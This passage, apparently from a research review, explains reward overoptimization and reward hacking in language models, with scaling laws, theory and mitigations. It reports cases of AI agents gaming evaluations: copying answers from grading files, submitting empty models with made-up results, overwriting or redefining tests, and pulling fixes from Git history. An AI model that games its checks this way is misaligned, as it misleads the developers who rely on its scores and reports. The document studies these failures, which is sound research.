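Those experiments, at OpenAI, measured the curve on real language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and called its score the gold reward. In each of 100,000 pairs of outputs, the output with the higher gold reward was labelled as the better one. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs, then optimized a policy against each proxy and checked the results against the gold reward.

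They did this in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy generates $n$ outputs and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy itself. The other way was reinforcement learning. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gains in gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\gamma d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\gamma\log d).$$

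In both formulas, the gold reward rises to a peak and then falls. The parameter $\alpha$ controls the rise and $\gamma$ the fall, and their values depend on the method and the proxy. In terms of $d$, the true gain in the worked example is $d(1.26-0.08d)$, which has the same form as the best-of-$n$ curve.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several and keeping what fitted, which would normally be a reason for caution. But they chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$ (about 10 nats).

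Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$, both to improve the policy and to make it worse. The divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which grows very slowly with $n$. Sampling would need about $4\times10^{27}$ outputs per prompt to reach the divergence at the peak in the worked example. Reinforcement learning can reach such large divergences because each update starts from the policy that earlier updates produced. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare the pressure that different methods apply. When they plotted gold reward against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike.

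Better proxies helped. Larger reward models had a smaller $\gamma$, and more preference data raised the gold reward and reduced its decline, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty, however, did not change the gold reward at any given KL divergence, so it only had the effect of stopping training early. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

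They also expected a larger policy to find the proxy's flaws faster, but it did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, and their gold rewards peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

That result comes from only two policy sizes, and later evidence on whether it holds generally is mixed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports something similar for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. These policies answered medical questions, and a weak model scored their answers against a list of criteria. The share of newly credited criteria that a panel of reference judges rejected grew at a similar rate for all three. In *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, stronger models had smaller gaps between their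 scores on visible and hidden tests, though none closed the gap. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), by contrast, hacking appeared only above a certain model size and was more common at 14 billion parameters than at 7 billion.

The design is also limited because the gold reward is itself a reward model of the same general kind as the proxies, so the two may share errors that a human judge would catch. The experiments measure how far a proxy departs from its labels under optimization pressure, but they don't measure any difference between those labels and what people want.

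### Overoptimization without reinforcement learning

If the pressure to exploit a reward's flaws comes from searching for high scores, a policy trained only on fixed examples should avoid reward hacking. Rafailov and colleagues tested methods that train a policy this way, the best known of which is direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO rearranges the formula for the ideal policy to express an output's reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that cancels when two outputs for the same prompt are compared. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss makes the policy its own reward model. Training is then ordinary classification on a fixed set of labelled pairs, with no sampling from the policy.

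Rafailov and colleagues trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, with seven values of $\beta$ for each, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the policies moved further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell, and the formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well. The smallest model overoptimized most, but with loose KL budgets even the largest did best after seeing a quarter of the data and then got worse.

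This result complicates the contrast between fitting and searching. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to the loss constraining only the relative probability of the two outputs in a pair. The policy can satisfy that loss while shifting probability to outputs that appear in no pair. An NLI classifier can't do the same, because it can only divide its probability among three labels. The range of outputs open to the model therefore matters more than it first seems, and the training method matters less.

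### How much pressure the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues saw that more preference data helped, but they found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$.

The argument treats training as a selection problem. Suppose the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $N$ draws beats the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. A budget of $K$ nats allows about as much selectivity as choosing one response out of $e^K$, which gives a gain proportional to $\sqrt K$. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and the data contains no information about the others. However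 large the KL budget, the policy cannot do better than to find the best response among those $2M$. The exact bound on the gain is

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. It holds however the developers fit their proxy. Aouad and colleagues also construct cases that come within a constant factor of it.

For developers, this means choosing a KL budget of about $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, while a larger one gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors without raising the ceiling. Because of the logarithm, adding data helps slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\log M$ from 6.4 to 12.6, and its square root by only 40%.

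To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-$N$ selection reached on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ accounted for 99.0%, and its difference from $\sqrt{\log M}$ was not statistically significant. Tests on the larger proxies favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$, at least when the labels contained no noise.

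That is good evidence that returns to preference data diminish sharply. It is weaker evidence about high optimization pressure, because Aouad and colleagues selected from or reweighted responses they had already sampled and never trained a policy by reinforcement learning. Their largest selection, from 8,192 responses, amounts to only 8 nats.

Nothing in the training of an NLI classifier corresponds to $K$. More data from the same source makes the classifier more accurate on that source, and its developers don't have to decide how much they can train on that data before further training does harm.

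### A weak cue with a large effect

Output length is an example of this in real preference data. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained policies on three datasets: WebGPT, with human judgements of answers to open-ended questions; Stack, with technical answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, with automatically generated dialogue. Reinforcement learning made the outputs longer on all three. To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, they sorted outputs into 20-token bands and compared the policy before and after training within each band. Any gain within a band comes from something other than length.

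| Dataset | Accuracy of "the longer answer is better" | Mean length before and after training (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2.0% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27.2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53.4% |

On WebGPT, the longer answer was preferred only 55.7% of the time, so length was barely better than chance as a cue and much weaker than the cues in SNLI. Yet the policy more than doubled the length of its answers, and nearly all of the extra reward came from doing so. The higher figure for Stack is partly because answers there were already close to the length limit before training began.

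The reward model had already exaggerated the length cue before any policy used it, so search was only part of the cause. Among eight answers to the same WebGPT question, the model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length, far stronger than the labels' 55.7% preference for longer answers would suggest. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most of the pairs, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to follow length.

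The researchers also dropped the reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. They used simulated judges, built on OpenAI models, to compare the policy's answers before and after reinforcement learning. The length-only policies won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 64% on RLCD and 59% on Stack, while policies trained with the learned reward models won 58%, 63% and 58%.

A preference for long answers among the judges can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original policy won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, although those answers were longer than the ones from the length-only policy. Training for length seems to have improved something else as well, perhaps by encouraging more descriptive answers. Either way, the learned reward models contributed very little beyond what rewarding length alone achieved.

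A stronger KL penalty kept WebGPT answers to an average of 120 tokens, but it also cut the reward gain from 0.82 to 0.20, and length still accounted for 85% of the remaining gain. The penalty reduced the amount of optimization without changing its direction much.

### Sibling models with and without reinforcement learning

Exploiting length is harmless compared with cheating on a task. The best-known comparison for cheating comes from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which gives a model office-like jobs with files and a command line, such as searching logs or building a data pipeline. The model can do these jobs honestly, but it can also find exploits. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of grading data and copied the answers from it. In another, a model read the script that checked submissions, noticed that it never opened the trained model's file, and submitted an empty model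 file along with made-up results.

The 13 models tested included DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining data. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The gap was similar in all four kinds of task.

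Thaman calls the comparison observational, which seems right. R1-Zero had more reinforcement learning than V3, but it also wasn't trained on the example answers, which might have taught it to work carefully. The experiment cannot separate these two effects. The result agrees with the before-and-after comparisons by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, in which gaming rose after reinforcement learning in all four pairs of models. Both studies measured task gaming, not how far the models exploited their own training rewards.

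Reinforcement learning alone also doesn't determine whether a model exploits loopholes. Thaman describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 as products of a broader training process that includes reinforcement learning. Neither model used exploits on the standard tasks, but on harder versions with the same loopholes, their rates were 1.8% and 1.2%. Neither increase is significant on its own, but the rate rose for all 13 models, reaching 22.3% for R1-Zero.

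### What the theory guarantees

Skalse and colleagues proved that developers essentially cannot choose a proxy that stands up to any amount of optimization. Their theorem covers any finite environment in which policies may act at random. A proxy is unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. Over all such policies, this is possible only if the proxy and the true reward rank every policy in exactly the same order, or if one of the two rates every policy the same. Ruling out bad policies doesn't help, because the theorem still holds for only the policies that come close to the maximum proxy reward.

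The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The reward function sets the weights, which define a direction in the space of those frequencies. If policies can vary continuously and the proxy and true reward have different directions, there is always a small change to the policy that raises one and lowers the other.

A cleaning robot, adapted from an example in the paper, illustrates this. The owner values three clean rooms equally, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either always or never clean each room, the proxy is safe, since no choice with a higher proxy score leaves fewer rooms clean. This changes if the robot can decide at random each day whether to clean a room. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time earns an average of 0.5 on the proxy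 and 1.5 on the true reward. Always cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

The theorem shows that a harmful step exists, but not that training will take it or how much harm would follow. In the worked example, the proxy is hackable, yet every increase in pressure up to $t=10$ improves the policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and they leave proxies that are safe under limited optimization to later work. The theorem also doesn't separate policies from classifiers. An NLI model is a policy whose only actions are three labels, and accuracy on SNLI is a hackable proxy for accuracy at inference in general. The two cases differ in how much true value a learner can lose while its score rises, which the theorem doesn't measure.

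Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) studied limited optimization in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies in small simulated environments, such as grids and random decision problems, on proxies at varying distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased. That figure depends on the mix of proxies they chose, so it isn't an estimate for chatbots, but it shows that a decline is common but far from inevitable.

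In their geometric explanation, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and training moves through it in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, this movement improves both at first. Eventually the path reaches a face and has to follow it. Moving along the face still raises the proxy, but more slowly, and may lower the true reward.

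This leads to a stopping rule. If developers know that the angle between the two rewards is at most $\theta$, they should stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below $\sin\theta$ times the magnitude of the proxy. Up to that point, no true reward within the allowed angle can have started to fall. In the experiments the rule prevented every decline, but it is conservative and lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It also needs a trustworthy value for $\theta$, because the guarantee fails if the real angle is larger. Developers who knew the angle precisely would already know a good deal about what their proxy gets wrong. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expensive checks such as expert judgement.

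### Were leaderboards a strong optimizer too?

This contrast is arguably too sharp, because NLI researchers collectively did search for the highest score. A single classifier only fits its data, but thousands of researchers spent years proposing models, comparing them on the same test sets and building on the winners.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites a worst-case result for such a search. After $i$ submissions to a test set of $N$ examples, someone who reacts cleverly to each score can inflate the next model's accuracy by on the order of $\sqrt{i/N}$. With 10,000 examples and 100 submissions, that is about ten percentage points. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015), a paper about leaderboards for machine learning competitions, mentions many complaints of "overfitting to the holdout" on the forums of Kaggle, which hosts such competitions.

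Studies of actual reuse found much less damage. Kaggle keeps part of each test set hidden for a final ranking, and a review comparing public and hidden scores across more than a hundred competitions found little sign of serious overfitting. Other researchers built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15%, but the models kept nearly the same order. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) attributes most of the drop to differences in the new images. The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls these findings deeply surprising.

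Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models, many of them on three tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding benchmarks. For each model type, they tried 30 training configurations and picked the best one twice, once by its score on separate validation data and once by its score on the test set. Picking on the test set inflated the scores, but usually by less than the ordinary variation between runs, and the ranking of the models barely changed. A research community, however, tries far more than 30 configurations.

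These studies don't fully answer the objection, because they test for overfitting to particular test examples, while an annotation artifact is present throughout the source. If researchers had collected a new SNLI test set in the same way, its contradictions would also have been full of "not", and a model that ranked first by using that cue would have stayed first. Rankings would therefore be stable whether leaderboards had selected for skill or for artifacts.

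The easy and hard test sets that Gururangan and colleagues built are more informative. Of their three models, DAM had the lowest overall accuracy and DIIN the highest. On MultiNLI, DIIN beat DAM by 2.3 points on the easy examples and by 8.3 points on the hard ones. On SNLI, the differences were 1.0 and 3.3 points. If selection by leaderboard had worked like reinforcement learning past the point where true performance peaks, the higher-scoring model would have done worse on the hard examples. The opposite happened, though three models are a small sample and the easy set left less room to improve.

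One likely reason is that a leaderboard gives very little feedback. A team submits an entire model and receives one number for the whole test set, while reinforcement learning scores individual outputs and adjusts the policy after each batch. Accuracy is also capped at 100%, so a model that has labelled every "not" example correctly can gain nothing more from "not". Similarity between models may have helped too. Fregonara and colleagues point to evidence that models trained on the same benchmark make very similar predictions, which leaves fewer differences to select on. *The Benchmark Lottery* mentions a large number of possible labels as another protection, but NLI had few labels.

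Blum and Hardt showed that a leaderboard stays reliable if it reports only clear improvements on the previous best. Researchers who ignore small differences have much the same effect. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) argue that this protection weakens on current leaderboards for language models, which score many tasks at once. With several criteria there are many ways to be best, so many more submissions produce informative feedback.

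Allouah and Duchi demonstrated the problem on four such benchmarks. Their attack submitted thousands of routers, each of which sent every prompt at random to one of two existing language models, then used the leaderboard's feedback to combine the routers by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, the combined router ranked first on the test set but not on held-out data in 48.5% of trials. This rose to 95.2% when the leaderboard showed the task-by-task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. Test sets of this kind can therefore fail when someone deliberately optimizes against them, much as a reward proxy can. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development optimizes that hard, but they note that the commercial stakes of language-model rankings now give developers a reason to try.

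## A policy writes the text it is scored on

An NLI model that has learned to associate "not" with contradiction cannot add "not" to a hypothesis, because it only chooses labels. A policy writes the text that the reward model scores, so it can put a rewarded feature into every answer. If lists score well, the policy may soon write every answer as a list.

### Expected error and expected reward

Training a classifier $f_\theta$ means minimizing its expected error over a fixed distribution $\mathcal D$ of examples. Training a policy $\pi$ means maximizing expected reward over outputs that the policy itself produces. With $c$ for the correct label, $\ell$ for the loss and the KL penalty left out, the two objectives are

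$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),c)\big],\qquad \max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

On the left, the distribution is fixed and the model appears inside the brackets, so a classifier can lower its error only by labelling the given examples differently. On the right, the scoring function $r$ is fixed and the model appears only in the distribution, so a policy can raise its reward only by changing what it writes.

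Developers usually check a reward model on held-out outputs of the reference policy. Let $B$ be the set of outputs that the reward model badly overrates, and let $\varepsilon$ be the share of reference outputs that fall into it. For a given prompt, the share among the trained policy's outputs is

$$\pi(B)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,\mathbb 1[y\in B]\right].$$

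The held-out check measures this average with every ratio equal to one. If training multiplied each output's probability by at most $M$, the share of overrated outputs would be at most $M\varepsilon$. But reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. An output that the reference policy would produce once in a billion attempts can become the trained policy's usual answer, and a held-out test of 10,000 outputs would almost certainly not include it.

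A classifier can also make more errors on text from another source, but usually nobody chose that text because it misleads the classifier. Reinforcement learning selects for outputs that the reward model scores highly, so the ones it overrates become more common and the ones it underrates become rarer.

### A familiar feature becomes more common

The simplest way for a policy to exploit a flaw is to produce more of something the labelled data already contains. Suppose a reward model overrates 10% of plain answers and 30% of structured ones. If half of the reference outputs are structured, it overrates 20% of them. A policy that structures every answer, and otherwise writes as before, raises that share to 30%. Held-out data can still bound the error, as long as somebody breaks the results down by the right feature, which in this case is structure.

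Past work on language benchmarks is most informative about exploits of this kind. The feature is in the data before training starts, so word counts, partial inputs and minimal edits can find it, as they found negation in SNLI, but they can't show how common it will become during training.

MIRI describes how several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often in early 2026. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and it scored outputs that mentioned mischievous creatures above similar outputs that did not. Models trained against it learned to mention creatures. OpenAI then used their outputs to fine-tune new models, which learned to do the same. Comparing the scores of similar answers with and without creatures could have exposed the preference before any policy learned it, but only if someone had thought to run that test.

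### Outputs unlike any that people labelled

Training can also lead a policy to produce outputs unlike any that labellers have seen. In the worked example above, the average output at $t=10$ is five standard deviations longer than the average labelled one, so no subgroup of the held-out data would cover outputs of that length. Wang and colleagues describe such outputs as falling in low-density regions of the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

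The same thing can happen with a score that wasn't learned from data. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would still reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark.

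The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

Among people trying to win, a higher score probably does reflect better racing, because the targets lie along the route. A classifier that judged recordings of human races by their scores might have been quite accurate, and it could not have steered a boat into the lagoon. But the agent's steering determined what it encountered next, and once it had learned the loop, most of its experience came from a part of the game where the score had nothing to do with racing.

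### Changing what produces the score

A coding agent's score comes from a program that runs tests, often on a machine the agent can alter. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists known ways to exploit this: editing or deleting tests, writing code that handles only the tested inputs, and exiting early with a signal that means success.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied one such loophole by training small language models on 992 programming problems. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution, but didn't show it the function. If the model wrote its own function with that name, the scoring program ran the model's version. A solution earned three points for passing either the real tests or the model's own, plus half a point for compiling. Outputs that replaced the tests were often rare at first but grew to more than half of the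 total. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) also built a coding environment in which a small model learned to overwrite its tests.

The loophole could exist even if the real tests graded every ordinary solution correctly. Checking the tests against held-out solutions would then find no errors.

Researchers left that loophole open on purpose, but *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training coding agents, describes accidental ones. In a training environment called CodeWorld, the model found a finished implementation in a project's build folder and copied it into place. In other tasks, agents used Git, a tool that stores a project's past versions, to look up the published fix. *Coding or Cheating?* explains that such leaks arise because developers usually copy a project's entire repository and reset it to the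 version before the fix, which can leave the later history inside.

Copied code may work perfectly, in which case the tests correctly pass it. The reward is still misplaced because the agent did not work out the solution, and neither the code nor the test results would reveal the copying. The *Maco-RL* developers removed the leaked material. They also isolated and restored protected test files so that an agent's edits to them could not affect its score.

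The formula for $\pi(B)$ would still hold if every command counted as part of the agent's output, and editing a test would then be an extreme case of an unfamiliar output. But labelled examples of good and bad code don't show who can write to a test file. The NLI record is of little help here, because no label that an NLI model assigned could alter the answer key.

### Selecting from a fixed pool

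Reinforcement learning combines optimization pressure with a learner that changes its own data, but choosing the best of $n$ samples applies that pressure without any learning. In the selection experiments by Aouad and colleagues, all 8,192 responses to each prompt existed before selection, so the researchers could score the whole pool of about a million responses with the gold reward model. Nobody can do this for a policy that is still in training, because most of what it will write does not exist yet.

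Selection alone can cause reward hacking. If a reward model overrates 1% of outputs and scores them above all the others, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 outputs returns one of them 63% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns for this reason that sampling more outputs (a larger $n$) can make reward hacking worse.

Best-of-$n$ selection can multiply an output's probability by at most $n$. With $n=8{,}192$, an output that the reference policy produces once in a billion attempts would appear less than once in 100,000 selections. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. In Gao and colleagues' experiments without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

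In the same experiments, Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning started with the larger gap between proxy and gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher. Writing new data lets a policy move further from the labelled outputs, but that does not make every step more harmful than selection.

### Performative prediction

Data can also depend on a model trained only to predict accurately. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default. If the estimate is high, the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls predictions performative when they change the outcomes they are meant to predict.

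To describe this, Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution $\mathcal D$ with $\mathcal D(\theta)$, the distribution that results from using the model with parameters $\theta$. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data it brings about:

$$\text{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big].$$

For an NLI model on a fixed benchmark, the data distribution $\mathcal D(\theta)$ is the same for every $\theta$, so the expected loss under it is ordinary expected error. For a policy, $\mathcal D(\theta)$ covers prompts and the policy's own outputs, so it depends on $\theta$. Perdomo and colleagues note that any performative prediction problem can be rewritten as a reinforcement learning problem, but that this hides much of the structure that makes the problem tractable.

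One of their examples shows how influence over the data can reward a wrong prediction. A coin comes with a visible mark, $X=1$ or $X=-1$, that affects its chance of landing heads. The model predicts a chance of $\tfrac12+\theta X$. The real chance depends partly on the prediction, and with illustrative numbers it is $\tfrac12+0.2X+0.25\,\theta X$. Their formulas then give three natural choices of $\theta$:

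| Choice of $\theta$ | Predicted chance of heads when $X=1$ | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, ignoring the model's influence | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| 0.267, performatively stable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| 0.4, performatively optimal | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

A performatively stable model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining would leave it unchanged. In this example, it also gives the exact chance of heads. But a model that overstates that chance by ten percentage points has the lowest error, because the overstatement makes the coin more predictable. An objective that includes the model's effect on its data therefore favours changing the data, even when this makes the predictions themselves less accurate.

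Perdomo and colleagues also analyse repeated retraining, in which developers fit a model, use it, collect the new data and fit again. They prove that this converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a minimum curvature) and the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. Otherwise it may never converge. For example, if the outcome is 0 when the model predicts at least one half and 1 when it predicts less, the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0.

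Stability also doesn't guarantee quality. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable models converge to the one with the highest performative risk. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) surveys later work, including methods that slow retraining to avoid large jumps between rounds. The original convergence theorem doesn't cover RLHF, because a large language model's loss is not strongly convex and its outputs depend strongly on its parameters.

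Strategic classification, a special case in which people alter their own features to get a better decision, more closely resembles RLHF. A loan applicant with features $x$ changes them to whatever $x'$ maximizes the benefit minus the cost of moving from $x$ to $x'$. A policy under a KL penalty solves a similar problem, with the reward as the benefit, $\beta$ times the KL divergence as the cost, and the reward model in place of the bank's classifier. In a simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, applicants could change features such as their number of open credit lines but not their age. A policy has no such fixed feature, because it writes every word that the reward model scores.

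### A correlation that fails under optimization

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make the change of distribution part of the definition of reward hacking. A reward function counts as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation, $\rho$, with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under a reference policy. Outside RLHF, the reference policy can be any ordinary way of behaving, such as a model of human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

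This definition is more practical than the one by Skalse and colleagues, under which almost every proxy is hackable. This definition excludes reward functions that were never related to the goal, and it does not count a mediocre result as hacking. It also allows the proxy and the true reward to differ by any amount in situations that the reference policy rarely or never reaches. But it is less sensitive to a decline in true value. In the worked example, the true value starts to fall after $t=10$, but the policy does not count as hacking under this definition until $t$ passes 20.

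One of their environments is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is for short commutes, and the proxy reward is for high average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on the proxy learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind the blockage stood still.

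Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the true reward. Write $\Delta\tilde R$ and $\Delta R$ for the policy's gains in proxy and true reward over the reference policy, and $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ for the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Then

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma}\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\left(\frac{\Delta\tilde R}{\tilde\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{ref}}}-1\right].$$

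Here $\mu$ is a policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action in it, giving less weight to later steps. The quantity $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) is zero when the two policies behave identically and grows very quickly when the trained policy does things the reference policy rarely did.

The bound guarantees an improvement whenever the proxy gain, in standard deviations, exceeds $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. A weaker correlation therefore requires more proxy gain for the same distance $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. If $\rho$ is the cosine of an angle between the two rewards, $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ is its sine, so the condition resembles the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues.

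To use the bound, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy reward during training. Unlike the usual KL penalty, this one uses χ² divergence and compares occupancy instead of the choice of action in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Comparing occupancy is equivalent to comparing actions for a chatbot that writes a single response, but the results can be very different for an agent that takes many steps.

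Second, $\chi^2$ penalizes rare behaviour more heavily than KL divergence does. Both are averages over outputs, and an output that has become $e^{10}$ times more probable enters the KL average as about 10 and the $\chi^2$ average as about 22,000. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a KL penalty can therefore fail to prevent nonsensical text.

They tested the method in four realistic environments and a simple gridworld. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty strength for each method.

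| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | Omits the political cost of some decisions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose monitoring (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin first | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
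| RLHF | Small reward model stands in for a larger one | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | Also rewards standing where all the tomatoes look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the policy ended up worse than the reference policy in every environment, although the proxy had correlated with the true reward in all of them. The $\chi^2$ penalty prevented this each time.

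The benefit varied a lot. In glucose monitoring, the penalized policy achieved about 86% of the improvement from training directly on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation it achieved about 11%, because staying close to a poor reference policy also rules out much better ones. For RLHF, the advantage over the KL penalty was 0.13, which is too small to establish a difference given a standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs.

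Choosing the best penalty strength also required the true reward, which developers usually lack. The theorem suggests a strength based on $\rho$, but measuring $\rho$ requires trusted scores for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. This is feasible for conversations but harder for test tampering, because the sample may not contain any.

### An exploit has to be sampled first

Because a policy writes its own data, reinforcement learning can reward an exploit only after the policy has produced it, a limitation that favours developers. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs with more than 19.3 million outputs, or about 59,000 per run. In a run of that size, an exploit that appears once in 1,000 outputs would turn up dozens of times even if training never reinforced it. One that appears once in a million outputs would have about a 6% chance of turning up in the run, unless other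 training made it more likely.

Exploits can be hard to find. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that models trained on coding tasks with many forms of reinforcement learning learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. EleutherAI has also looked at whether developers could use the hacking rate to judge a run's safety in advance. If the rate is low enough compared with the number of outputs in the run, the run is very unlikely to produce a reward hacker. But such low rates are hard to measure because many different pieces of text can carry out the same hack.

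A policy can also learn about exploits from training text rather than find them by chance. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes training models on synthetic documents that mention specific tricks, such as ending a program before a failing test can run. Ordinary training text that discusses these tricks may have a similar effect.

Once an exploit appears, training can amplify it quickly. The method that Deng and colleagues used generates a group of outputs for each prompt. It reinforces each output according to how many standard deviations its reward lies above the group's average. If $k$ out of $n$ outputs earn full reward and the rest earn the same lower amount, each successful output receives a signal of

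$$\sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k}}.$$

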